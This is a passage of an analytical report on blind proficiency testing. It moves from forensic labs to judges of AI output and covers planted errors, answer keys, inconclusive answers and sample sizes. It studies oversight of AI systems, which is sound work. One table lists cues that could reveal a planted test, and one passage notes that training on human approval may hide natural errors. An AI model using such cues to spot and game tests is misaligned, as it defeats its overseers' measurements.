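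These results also can't show whether Houston's examiners work differently when they know they are being tested, because nobody gave them the same items openly. Test 23-5262 involved different examiners, guns and laboratory rules, so comparing its many false matches with Houston's record doesn't show that blind testing makes examiners more accurate.

The fingerprint results show more clearly what a blind test can add. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2021), a summary from a US research center for forensic statistics, covers 376 prints in 144 blind cases. Examiners made no false matches, but they reported no match for 41% of the prints, even though the person who left each print was in the database.

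Most of these misses seem to have begun with the computer search. It listed the right person among its top ten candidates only 41.7% of the time, and when it did, examiners wrongly rejected the match just twice. An announced test that gave examiners two prints to compare would not have revealed this weakness. An AI evaluation program could have the same kind of weakness if software chose which answers or passages its judges saw.

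### What it costs, and why few have followed

Most of Houston's blind tests are cheap to make. The center spent about $30,000 on supplies for them in 2018, nearly $29,000 of it on toxicology, mainly for blood samples. It spent about $28,000 that year on announced tests from outside companies. The firearms tests cost nothing in supplies because managers used guns that the laboratory already had or that the police were about to destroy.

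These figures exclude labor. Five members of the Quality Division contribute to the program, though one person does most of the work. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a laboratory would need at least two full-time staff for such a program.

Neuman and colleagues knew of few other forensic laboratories that had introduced blind tests and published the results. Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards met laboratory directors and quality managers in 2018 to discuss why, and *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (2020) describes logistical and cultural obstacles. Houston relies on police cooperation, access to police records and a quality division that smaller laboratories may not have. Laboratories may also need legal permission to put invented people and crimes into official databases, according to *Double Blind System Testing* (2019), a framework from ANZPAA, the joint advisory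 agency of the Australian and New Zealand police forces.

Opposition from examiners may be less of a problem than managers fear. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners*, a survey of 338 fingerprint examiners, found that they generally had no strong views on blind testing. Those whose laboratories used it viewed it more favorably. Experience with blind testing may have improved their opinion of it, but laboratories with more receptive staff may also have been more likely to adopt it.

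Houston still runs its program, but on a smaller scale. The Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026) lists a 2025 goal of 348 tests, or 29 a month, including blind verifications. The 2018 goals totaled 71 a month. The biggest cut was in seized drugs, from 30 a month to 6. The center originally aimed to test 5% of each section's cases, so it must now be handling fewer cases, testing a smaller share of them, or both.

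Blind testing doesn't protect a laboratory from every failure. FOX 26's *Forensic issues could plague Takeoff murder trial*, a local television report, cites court documents suggesting that 392 criminal cases could be in jeopardy because of an analyst the center had fired. This doesn't show that the blind tests failed, because they sample only a small part of the center's work and, according to Hundl and colleagues, didn't cover its crime scene unit.

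### Hidden tests in other trades

Airport security, school examinations and machine translation contests also mix test items into real work, but each determines the right answers to those items differently.

| Trade | Hidden item | How the right answer is known | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport X-ray screening | A computer adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag | The computer put it there | The screener learns at once whether they caught it |
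| Examination marking | A script that senior examiners have already marked | The senior examiners' agreed mark | An examiner who strays too far from that mark may have to stop marking |
| Machine translation contests | A copy of a translation with some of its words replaced | The damaged copy must be worse than the original | Organizers discard ratings from people who don't score the damaged copies lower |

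The airport method, called threat image projection, is the closest match to planting errors in AI output. Real bombs are extremely rare, so the added images also give screeners something to find and immediate feedback on their misses. Both could help judges who rarely see a serious flaw. But the images measure only how often screeners catch threats, so an airport must separately measure how often they flag harmless bags.

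Pre-marked scripts suit work where quality is a matter of degree, but the answer key is only the senior examiners' consensus. If they all miss the same thing, an examiner who notices it will look inaccurate.

The damaged translations avoid this problem because nobody needs to know what score the original deserves. But they mostly identify people who aren't paying attention, not those who can't tell a good translation from a very good one.

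### Not knowing who made it

A judge can also be blind to who or what produced an item, which is separate from not knowing about a test. A judge may know that every item is part of a test without knowing which model wrote it, or may review an answer labelled with its source without realizing that someone planted an error in it.

Studies that compare AI and human work often hide the source from the judges. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) describes a study of 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal, in which two editors rated reviews without knowing which were AI-written. They scored the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in King and Worthington's own blind comparisons, former journal editors also preferred the AI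 reviews in most cases.

A label can change how people respond to identical work. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise already scored 5 out of 10. They told each teacher, at random, that the score came from either a colleague or an AI system.

The score was always 5, which was never the fair score. Half the teachers saw an exercise with four of its five answers marked correct, which deserved 8, so 5 was too harsh. The other half saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2, so 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own score, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

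| Proposed score | Average error, "from a colleague" | Average error, "from AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh score less when they thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error when the score was labeled as human. The label made no statistically significant difference to how much teachers corrected the lenient score. The headline of Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore too general.

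The explanation is less certain than the effect. Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to teachers' belief in the AI's ability, but they report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both situations. They also asked about these beliefs only after the teachers had given their scores.

The label may have a different effect on other tasks. A University of Cambridge team shortened AI-written comments on student essays to the length of human ones. Staff and students then couldn't tell them apart, but their approval fell once they learned which comments were AI-written, according to a report in a Chinese science newspaper (张 (2026), in *学术评判中，“AI考官”能被委以重任吗*). An evaluation program therefore can't correct for the label by assuming that it always biases judges in the same direction.

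Judges can also be blind to each other's verdicts. In Houston, 8 of the 40 blind verifications led to a discussion because the two examiners had reached different conclusions. In the 51 firearms test cases, the second examiner could normally see the first one's conclusions, and the center has recorded only one such disagreement since it introduced a formal policy in 2018. The cases differed, so the comparison only weakly suggests that seeing the first conclusion makes disagreement less likely, but it is consistent with Mattijssen and colleagues' study of firearms examiners.

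### How to hide tests from judges of AI output

An AI program can hide a test more easily than a crime laboratory, because it needs no police officers, property rooms or invented suspects. But judges who read similar answers every day may notice small oddities, as Houston's analysts did. The comparisons in the right-hand column below are inferences.

| What gave away a test in Houston | What might give away a planted AI answer |
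|---|---|
| Handwriting too neat for a police officer's | A request with none of the typos or missing details of real users' requests |
| Several kits with consecutive case numbers in one batch | Several planted answers with neighboring ID numbers |
| Two analysts near each other with almost identical results | Two judges comparing notes on the same answer |
| A gun from the laboratory's own collection | An answer the judges have already seen in training |
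| The Quality Division's name in the record of who had handled an item | The name of the person who planted the error in a file's edit history |
| Fingerprints where nobody would normally hold a crowbar | A glaring mistake in an otherwise excellent answer |

Quality Division staff disguised their handwriting by writing messily or with the wrong hand. ANZPAA suggests copying an old case and changing the details. A program that tests judges of AI output could similarly start from a real request and a real answer, though making the planted error realistic is harder. It should also mix in some answers known to be sound, without telling the judges, to measure how often they wrongly flag them.

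Judges could have a button for reporting a suspected test, and the program could then analyze recognized tests separately. It should also record wrong guesses, since a judge who constantly suspects a test may be more careful than usual on ordinary work. Even a correct guess may be luck, as when one Houston examiner identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun.

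Someone outside the judging team should prepare the test items and keep the answer key. ANZPAA favors outside administrators, who are more independent and less likely to reveal that a test is under way, though they need detailed knowledge of each laboratory's work. It also suggests that laboratories could write tests for one another. AI developers could do the same if they are willing to share examples of their judges' ordinary work.

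The program could also hide which model wrote each answer by removing model names from every item, mixing answers from different models and asking judges for a verdict before showing them anyone else's. Judges may still recognize a model by its style, so the program could afterwards ask them to guess which model wrote each answer and check whether they guess better than chance.

Hiding the source isn't always right, though. If a judge normally checks scores from an automated grader, removing the grader's name would test a different job. Goulas and colleagues' results suggest planting both overly harsh and overly lenient scores, because judges may be good at correcting only one kind.

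To measure the effect of knowing about a test, the program could randomly assign comparable items to an announced test or to ordinary work, then compare the judges' d′ and criterion in the two settings. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) sent samples to 50 commercial laboratories both openly and blind in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*.

### What judges should know and agree to

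Covert testing involves deception, and judges may reasonably resent it if they find out by accident. Houston's analysts know that the program exists but not which cases are tests. This seems the best approach for AI evaluation too, because judges can consent to being tested without knowing which items are tests.

The warning itself may change how judges work, but if they can't tell the test items from the rest, they will have to take the same extra care with everything. The tests will still measure how judges ordinarily work under the program, though the results may no longer apply if testing stops. The extra care could also be a benefit. Hundl and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that blind testing could reduce error rates by as much as 46%, depending partly on the penalties people face.

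Before they start, judges should know roughly how many planted items to expect, what the testing program records, who will see their results and whether they could lose work over a poor result. They should receive their normal pay for planted items. They also need a way to challenge the answer key, because the tester may have made the mistake. An analyst in Houston correctly reported methamphetamine in what should have been a pure cocaine sample. The Quality Division had contaminated the sample while preparing it.

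ANZPAA recommends telling people after a test whether their conclusions matched the truth, not just whether they were "consistent with expectations". It also advises writing the marking rules in advance and preventing anyone from adding to the case notes once the test is revealed. An AI evaluation program could lock a judge's comments before discussing them. Revealing an item makes it unusable as a blind test for that judge, so the program will need a supply of new items.

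The program must also protect people who never agreed to take part. A planted answer with a dangerous drug dose must not reach a patient, even if the judge approves it. The program should also keep planted answers out of the generator's score and training data, because a judge who misses the error would otherwise train the generator to repeat it.

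## Where do the right answers for testing judges come from?

Testing a judge requires an answer key more reliable than the judge. When AI systems made mistakes that any specialist could see, a specialist could write the key. As the systems approach or pass expert level, specialists begin to miss the same flaws as the judges they check.

Parts of mathematics may have reached that point. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system that checks mathematical arguments, found a significant mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints on major research problems. OpenAI's own review had missed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after correction. A program for testing judges that used OpenAI's review as its answer key would have listed all 11 papers as free of error.

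*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that OSVerify worked without a formal proof checker, so it could have been wrong too, but experts confirmed the errors it found. Confirming a mistake is usually easier than finding one, so AI checkers can help a program collect outputs with known flaws. They help less with collecting sound outputs, because a checker that finds nothing may have missed a flaw. In one case, OSVerify found a major error in an AI-assisted proof, and GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof. Three further AI reviews found nothing wrong with the repaired version, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

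Of the main sources of answer keys, mechanical checks are the most reliable, followed by planted errors, then later events and slow expert review, and finally consensus. This ranking is rough, since a careful panel can be better than a carelessly planted error. The most reliable checks cover only a small part of what judges do.

### What a computer can settle

Lean is a computer language for writing a theorem and its proof so precisely that a program can check every step. If the program accepts the proof, a judge who calls it invalid is wrong. But people still have to make sure the theorem is the one they care about.

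In 2026 OpenAI produced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. A committee of five experts spent part of November comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the computer had confirmed that the proof was valid, and the hard question was whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced.

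At first, the formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which proof checkers don't test for.

A formal statement can contain errors that are easy to overlook. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it in Lean, and that failure would reveal the mistake. A mistake that made a theorem too easy would be harder to notice, because the proof would still pass Lean's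 check.

Sometimes the code doesn't cover a paper's main claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% with some Lean code. According to Xena, of 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a program that treated "comes with Lean code" as "correct" would have no basis for its verdict on those papers.

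Checking a statement can also be a large job. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest ones.

Software tests are a weaker kind of mechanical check because they verify only the behavior they cover. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment on AI-written code, the billing program that ignored refunds passed its automatic check. Most of what judges evaluate has no mechanical check.

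### Planted errors

People who test judges can insert an error into an output, which gives them at least one known flaw even when they can't be sure the original was sound.

In *EduPanel*, the study of teaching videos, 12 experts first scored 12 videos on ten criteria without help. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, and said how much they agreed with each one. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away on a five-point scale. The experts knew the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 51% of the overly generous scores and 40% of the overly harsh ones.

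The experts could also revise their own scores, but seldom did. They changed 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. The researchers conclude that experts often recognize a bad score without changing their own. But an expert who had already scored a video accurately had no reason to change that score after seeing a wrong one from the AI, so the low revision rate is not a sign of poor judgment.

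Planted errors can be much subtler. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from published machine learning papers and had a language model add one flaw to each, such as tuning a system on the data later used to test it. The typical edit changed 2% of the text. They built 1,858 pairs of original and altered experiments to test whether AI models could tell which design was sounder. The original therefore only had to be better than the altered version, not perfect.

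Test items that are presumed sound may have flaws of their own. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI review systems. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, because nobody had established what else was wrong with the papers, and any extra comment from a system could have been a false alarm or a real discovery.

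Litvak's first set of errors was too easy, so Litvak made them harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. For example, Litvak removed a sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. The best system caught 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had cut the statements about whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged that these were missing.

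People may also miss deletions, since a deletion leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong, but Litvak tested only AI systems. Testing judges only with inserted mistakes would not show whether they notice what is missing.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble natural ones. Litvak acknowledges that real papers may contain different errors, or the same kinds in different proportions. The planted errors were spread evenly across categories, but the kinds that reviewers miss might be the most common or most important in practice.

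The way researchers choose planted errors gives some reason to expect a difference. In *EduPanel*, researchers kept a planted error only if an expert could verify it from the video itself. They also found a natural error that would probably have failed this rule. The narration in a video about meiosis, a form of cell division, placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. The AI flagged the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

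Testers can plant only errors they understand, but the most worrying natural errors are ones nobody has recognized. Training on human approval could make natural errors harder to catch relative to planted ones, because it may filter out the natural errors that people notice but can't filter planted ones. A judge's catch rate on planted errors therefore probably overestimates their catch rate on natural ones. It can still show which of two judges is better at finding the kind of error planted, or whether one judge has changed, as long as the planted errors stay the same in kind and difficulty.

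### Later events and slow review

The right answer sometimes becomes known later, for example when a published paper is corrected or retracted. SPOT, a benchmark that Ebadian and colleagues mention, is built from real errors that led to such corrections or retractions. OpenAI's October release has already produced some similar examples. Three papers, none of which had Lean code, had to be retracted because of a sign error.

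These errors are natural, so a testing program could use them to check whether its planted errors are realistic. But such a collection includes only errors that somebody noticed, so a paper without a correction may still contain errors. The old claim of one fingerprint error in 11 million cases also counted only the errors that had been noticed. Waiting for errors to surface is also impractical when systems change every few months, because a program may have stopped using a generator by the time anyone learns which of its answers were wrong.

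A program can get answers sooner by giving experts more time than its judges have. First Proof, a test of AI systems on research-level mathematics, uses expert referees this way. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), each AI system had 24 hours to produce a proof for the second batch of ten problems. Two or three referees reviewed each submission, and a proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. On a problem about lattices, all three referees found two of the submissions flawless and rejected a third. Creating, testing and grading the batch took from March to June 2026.

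Extra time probably helps, since the slower judges in Popov and colleagues' translation study marked far more errors, though they were also better qualified. A panel can also look things up. One person with a biology textbook would have found the mistake in the meiosis video and produced a better answer key than the votes of 12 experts without a textbook.

However, a panel's answer is still a human judgment, and more time won't help its members find a flaw that none of them would recognize. A program could measure how often a panel misses flaws by planting errors in some of the outputs it reviews.

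### TASTE and the limits of consensus

For some work, none of these methods is practical. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied whether AI models could recognize good AI safety research proposals. These proposals have no answer key, and carrying them all out would take years. On the hardest tasks to verify, they write, "we have to use human judgment as ground truth".

Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, three for each. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

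To test these scores, Baig and colleagues used them to work out which of two proposals each researcher preferred. They then checked how often the two researchers in the other discussion pair had the same preference. Random choices would agree about 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
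| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The headline rise in agreement, from 53% to 68%, compares different sets of preferences. The 53% covers everyone's initial preferences, while the 68% covers only preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion. Across all confidence levels, agreement fell slightly after discussion. Among confident researchers, it rose from 59% to 68%, but this could easily be chance because there were only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after.

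Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals for the final test. Each label came from one researcher, who was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared each label with two scores, one for each proposal, drawn at random from researchers who hadn't discussed that proposal with the first researcher. The higher score matched the label in 77% of the 85 pairs where this comparison was possible. The more usual measure, which requires another researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

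Much of the increase from 53% to 77% probably comes from leaving out the pairs the researchers were most likely to disagree about, so it doesn't mean that they became better judges. Leaving those pairs out makes sense for a benchmark that needs clear answers, but the benchmark then can't measure how well anyone judges the closer cases.

The 77% agreement between researchers doesn't establish how many of their labels are right. Two researchers who made mistakes independently and were each right about 87% of the time would agree about 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). But two who shared mistaken preferences could agree just as often and be right no more than half the time. All ten researchers came from one fellowship program or one research center, so they may well share preferences. The best AI model in the study, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. That probably reflects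 weaker judgment, but a judge with more insight than the ten researchers could also get a low score.

The researchers' discussions show that some of their disagreements had no right answer. About 17% of all the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work. A conversation can fix both. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, which an experiment might settle. But 21% arose because researchers weighted importance, novelty and practicality differently, and in those cases a consensus answer only reflects what most people prefer.

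Other researchers have judged research ideas by later citations, conference acceptance or the results of the proposed experiments. Citations partly measure popularity. Experimental results come closest to ground truth, though a good idea can still fail.

Consensus can also override an answer the testers already know. In the firearms test in which the suspect's gun had fired none of the bullets, the company that ran the test accepted "inconclusive" as well as "no" for the three harder bullets, partly because "inconclusive" was the most common answer. Examiners answered "no" 272 times for those bullets and "inconclusive" 407 times. If the company had accepted only the most common answer, it would have marked all 272 correct answers wrong.

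The professional association's committee similarly objected that consensus scoring can penalize an unusually skilled examiner. Scurich and Albright call this objection moot because, they argue, no empirical method can distinguish skilled examiners from unskilled ones. But a test with known answers can do this if the testers score it by those answers. Scurich and Albright do want the field to rely less on consensus, and suggest that instruments that measure the similarity of marks could help replace it.

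### When the key is wrong

Even a small share of wrong answers in an answer key can distort a test of good judges. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the key is wrong on 10% of the questions. A judge who is right 95% of the time would score about 86%, if the judge's mistakes were unrelated to the key's. A perfect judge would score 90%, and one who made exactly the same mistakes as the key would score 100%.

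As judges improve, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. The share would be about a fifth for a judge who is right 70% of the time and about two thirds for one who is right 95% of the time.

An audit of *Tampered ML* found this pattern when AI models took the test. Ebadian and colleagues asked people with graduate-level training in machine learning to review 210 items. Reviewers first chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original. They then saw the answer and decided whether the planted flaw was real and serious enough to make the altered design worse. The table groups the items by how many of three leading AI models answered correctly.

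| Models that chose the original | Items reviewed | Items judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 52 (66%) |
| One | 43 | 32 (74%) |
| Two | 47 | 44 (94%) |
| All three | 41 | 38 (93%) |

Reviewers rejected or doubted 44 items. For most of these, they agreed that the edit had changed the method but thought the new version was a reasonable alternative, or that the harm depended on details the item didn't give. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid, after adjusting for the large share of hard items in the sample. If the sample is typical, about 100 of the 290 items that all three models missed have doubtful answers, so some of the benchmark's apparent difficulty comes from errors in the answer key.

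The audit may overstate how accurate the answer key is. Before seeing the answer, reviewers chose the original design in only 59% of items. They preferred the altered design in 73 items, but accepted the key in 46 of those after reading the explanation. The explanation may have pointed out a flaw they had overlooked, or they may have deferred to it. Only one person reviewed each item, so we don't know how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

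Letting an AI system help write the key can bias the key toward that system's answers. In *EduPanel*, one researcher set the final scores after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. The AI's scores differed from this key by 0.55 points on average, but from the experts' own consensus by 0.85. The AI may have been closer to the key partly because it was right where the experts were wrong, as with the meiosis video, but its comments may also have swayed the researcher.

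A program should recheck the items on which its best judges disagree with the answer key, along with a random sample of those on which they agree. If it rechecked only the disagreements, every correction would raise the judges' scores, and it would miss any errors in the rest. Ebadian and colleagues' reviewers doubted 3 of the 41 items on which all three models' answers had matched the key. People who haven't seen the key should do the rechecking.

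## How is a judge's error rate calculated, and how many test items does it take?

Judges sometimes answer "cannot tell", and how a program counts those answers can double its reported error rate. In test 23-5262, the 840 answers about the three difficult bullets consisted of 161 false matches, 272 correct answers of "no" and 407 answers of "inconclusive".

| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Calculation | Error rate |
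|---|---|---|
| Not an error | 161 of 840 | 19% |
| Left out | 161 of 433 | 37% |
| An error | 568 of 840 | 68% |

Scurich and Albright say that leaving out inconclusive answers raises the error rate to as much as 35%, but the counts in their table give 37%.

### How to count "cannot tell"

AFTE, the firearms examiners' association, traditionally never counted an inconclusive answer as an error. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) defend a similar rule for their study of handwriting examiners, which counted inconclusive answers as neither errors nor correct answers. But if those answers stay in the total, each one lowers the error rate, so examiners can improve their results by answering "inconclusive" on hard items.

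PCAST, the presidential science advisers, suggested leaving inconclusive answers out of the error rate calculation. In Monson and colleagues' firearms study, that would raise the false-positive rate for bullets from 0.7% to about 2%, because most answers about bullets from different guns were inconclusive. The higher figure measures how often examiners were wrong when they gave a definite answer about such bullets, but not how rarely they gave one.

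Dror and Scurich proposed in 2020 that "inconclusive" should count as an error when the evidence was good enough for a definite answer, as judged by a panel or the consensus of examiners. Examiners do seem to differ in how readily they answer "inconclusive". In the palm-print study that Khan and Carriquiry reanalyzed, when one examiner called a comparison inconclusive, another reached a decision on it 61% of the time. But this disagreement also makes the proposal hard to apply. On 117 of the pairs from different people, at least one examiner answered "inconclusive", but a majority did so on fewer than 30% of those pairs.

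Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, argue that two error rates can't describe a test with three possible answers. They imagine one method that always gives "inconclusive" and another that is always right. Both have a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate of zero. They therefore recommend reporting how often each answer occurs for each kind of item, which takes six numbers. The results of Houston's blind firearms tests, reported by Neuman and colleagues, look like this:

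| | Match | Inconclusive | Non-match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun (386 comparisons) | 267 (69%) | 119 (31%) | 0 |
| Different guns (143 comparisons) | 0 | 106 (74%) | 37 (26%) |

In the table, "inconclusive" was 2.4 times as common when the guns differed, so in these tests it was weak evidence of a non-match. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, by Guyll and colleagues (2023), uses ratios like this to express how strong each answer is as evidence.

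Swofford and colleagues also distinguish how accurate a method is from whether the expert followed it. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" when the evidence met the laboratory's criteria for a match has used the method wrongly but hasn't said anything false. This distinction seems the most useful way to settle the dispute, though it only works where the criteria are written clearly enough to check.

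Thompson's model of fingerprint examiners helps explain why Scurich and Albright prefer confidence ratings to "inconclusive". In the model, examiners have two thresholds, one for declaring a match and a lower one for ruling it out, and they answer "inconclusive" when the similarity falls between them. If they lowered the bottom threshold by 0.7 standard deviations, their rate of wrongly ruling out a match would fall from about 7% to 2.5%, but they would also correctly rule out only 69% of the non-matches instead of 89%. They would be no better at comparing prints, and confidence ratings make it easier to see that only the threshold has moved. Ratings are less helpful if judges' confidence is barely related to their accuracy, as several studies of AI output have found. A program also still needs a verdict before it can release or reject an answer.

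In AI evaluation, the rule for counting "cannot tell" answers should depend on what happens to those outputs next. Suppose a judge sees 100 flawed answers, flags 60, passes 10 and can't decide about 30. If the undecided answers go out to users, the judge has stopped 60% of the flawed answers. If they go to a specialist, the judge has kept 90% from going straight to users, though the specialist may still miss some. The people running the program should choose the rule before the test so that they can't pick whichever one gives the better score.

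### Unanswered items

Skipped items create a similar problem. Suppose a judge receives 100 flawed answers, skips 40 and catches 54 of the other 60. The reported catch rate is 90%. The true rate is 54% if the judge would have missed all 40 skipped answers, and 94% if the judge would have caught them all. Adding more items won't narrow that range if judges keep skipping the same share.

The possible false-positive rate of 8.4% in the palm-print study comes from a model in which examiners may be less likely to respond when they would have been wrong. When Khan and Carriquiry also treated inconclusive answers as missing, the rate rose to 28%. They believe more information about the examiners and prints would lower these figures.

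They also point out that all 12 false positives in the study came from examiners who responded to more than half of their items. This pattern is consistent with the other examiners skipping items they might get wrong. But it is weaker evidence of that than it first appears, because people who answer more items also have more chances to make a mistake.

### What a perfect score proves

A judge who makes no errors on a short test may still have a substantial error rate. If the true error rate is p and the items are independent, the chance of getting all n items right is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so this is the approximate upper 95% limit on the error rate after no errors in n items. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody in a trial suffered, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

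Houston's 51 blind firearms cases produced no false matches or false exclusions, but by this rule the error rate in such cases could still be as high as about 6%. The 6% is an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using the rule to assign a frequency to an unobserved side effect can make it seem more common than it is.

The uncertainty is also large when a judge makes a few mistakes. A judge who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Two judges who catch 18 and 15 of the 20 might be equally good.

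### Why 570 comparisons are not 570 tests

The 51 Houston cases contained 570 determinations, but only the 143 comparisons of different guns could have produced a false match. The upper limit on the false-match rate is therefore 3 divided by 143, or about 2%, not the 0.5% that dividing by 570 would give. Examiners gave a definite answer in only 37 of those 143 comparisons, so the upper limit on the error rate for definite answers about different guns is about 8%.

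Even these limits are too low, because they were calculated as if every comparison were independent. Examiners often compared the same bullet with several others, so one badly marked bullet could make all of those comparisons difficult. Some guns also mark all their bullets poorly, and one case contained 41 items. One person was the primary examiner for 148 of the 570 determinations. If that person was unusually careful, the overall result would look better than the laboratory's normal work.

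Statisticians handle such clusters by calculating how many independent items would carry the same information:

effective number = total items / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of items in each cluster, and ρ measures how strongly results within a cluster go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The Houston cases contained about 11 determinations each. If ρ were 0.2, the 570 determinations would be worth about 190 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would be worth 51, the number of cases. Nobody can calculate ρ for errors from these cases because they contained no errors, so the cautious choice is to use the number of cases as the sample size.

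Several judges' verdicts on the same item also form a cluster. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges that chose the better of two answers. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so ten votes on a pair carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. They then drew many samples of 100 pairs and tested whether the judges favored the better answers. Treating all 1,000 votes in a sample as independent gave a statistically significant result in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted as one observation.

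Human judges may share more or fewer errors than these AI judges did, but either way an evaluation program can avoid the mistake by repeatedly resampling whole clusters and measuring how much the result varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared 65,704 pairs of review comments, but calculated its confidence intervals by resampling the 82 scientific papers that the comments were about.

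### How many items reveal a decline

Suppose a judge used to catch 90% of flaws and the program wants to know if this has fallen to 75%. It needs about 80 flawed items before the suspected change and 80 after it. This assumes a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and detects a real fall of this size 80% of the time. The approximate formula is:

n = 6.2 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

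The two catch rates are p₁ and p₂, and 6.2 comes from the chosen false-alarm and detection rates. For a drop from 90% to 75%, the formula gives 76 test items, and a slightly more exact version gives 79. Smaller drops require far more items.

| Catch rate falls from 90% to | Flawed items needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 25 |
| 75% | about 80 |
| 80% | about 160 |
| 85% | about 540 |

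These numbers include only flawed items. If the program hides planted errors in ordinary work and only 5% of outputs contain one, a judge must review 1,600 outputs to see 80 flawed ones. This is feasible for short answers. But in Patwardhan and colleagues' study of professional work, each comparison took over an hour, so the 80 flawed items alone would take a judge at least two full working weeks.

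A program with 20 judges should also expect about one false alarm per round of testing, even if nobody's accuracy has changed. Retesting a judge who triggers an alarm is fairer than dismissing them.

### What pooling gains and hides

A program can reach 80 items much faster by pooling results across judges. Eight judges with ten flawed items each are enough to detect a fall from 90% to 75% that affects them all. Ideally, each judge should see different items, because eight verdicts on each of the same ten items provide less information than verdicts on 80 different items. But comparisons between judges are fairer when they see the same items, so a program may want to include some shared items as well.

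Pooling judges' results works badly when only one judge has declined, because the whole group appears to have declined moderately. In Russell and colleagues' study of people who identify AI-written articles, the five experts together caught about 95% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles and 79% of the o1-Pro articles. All of that decline came from Expert 3.

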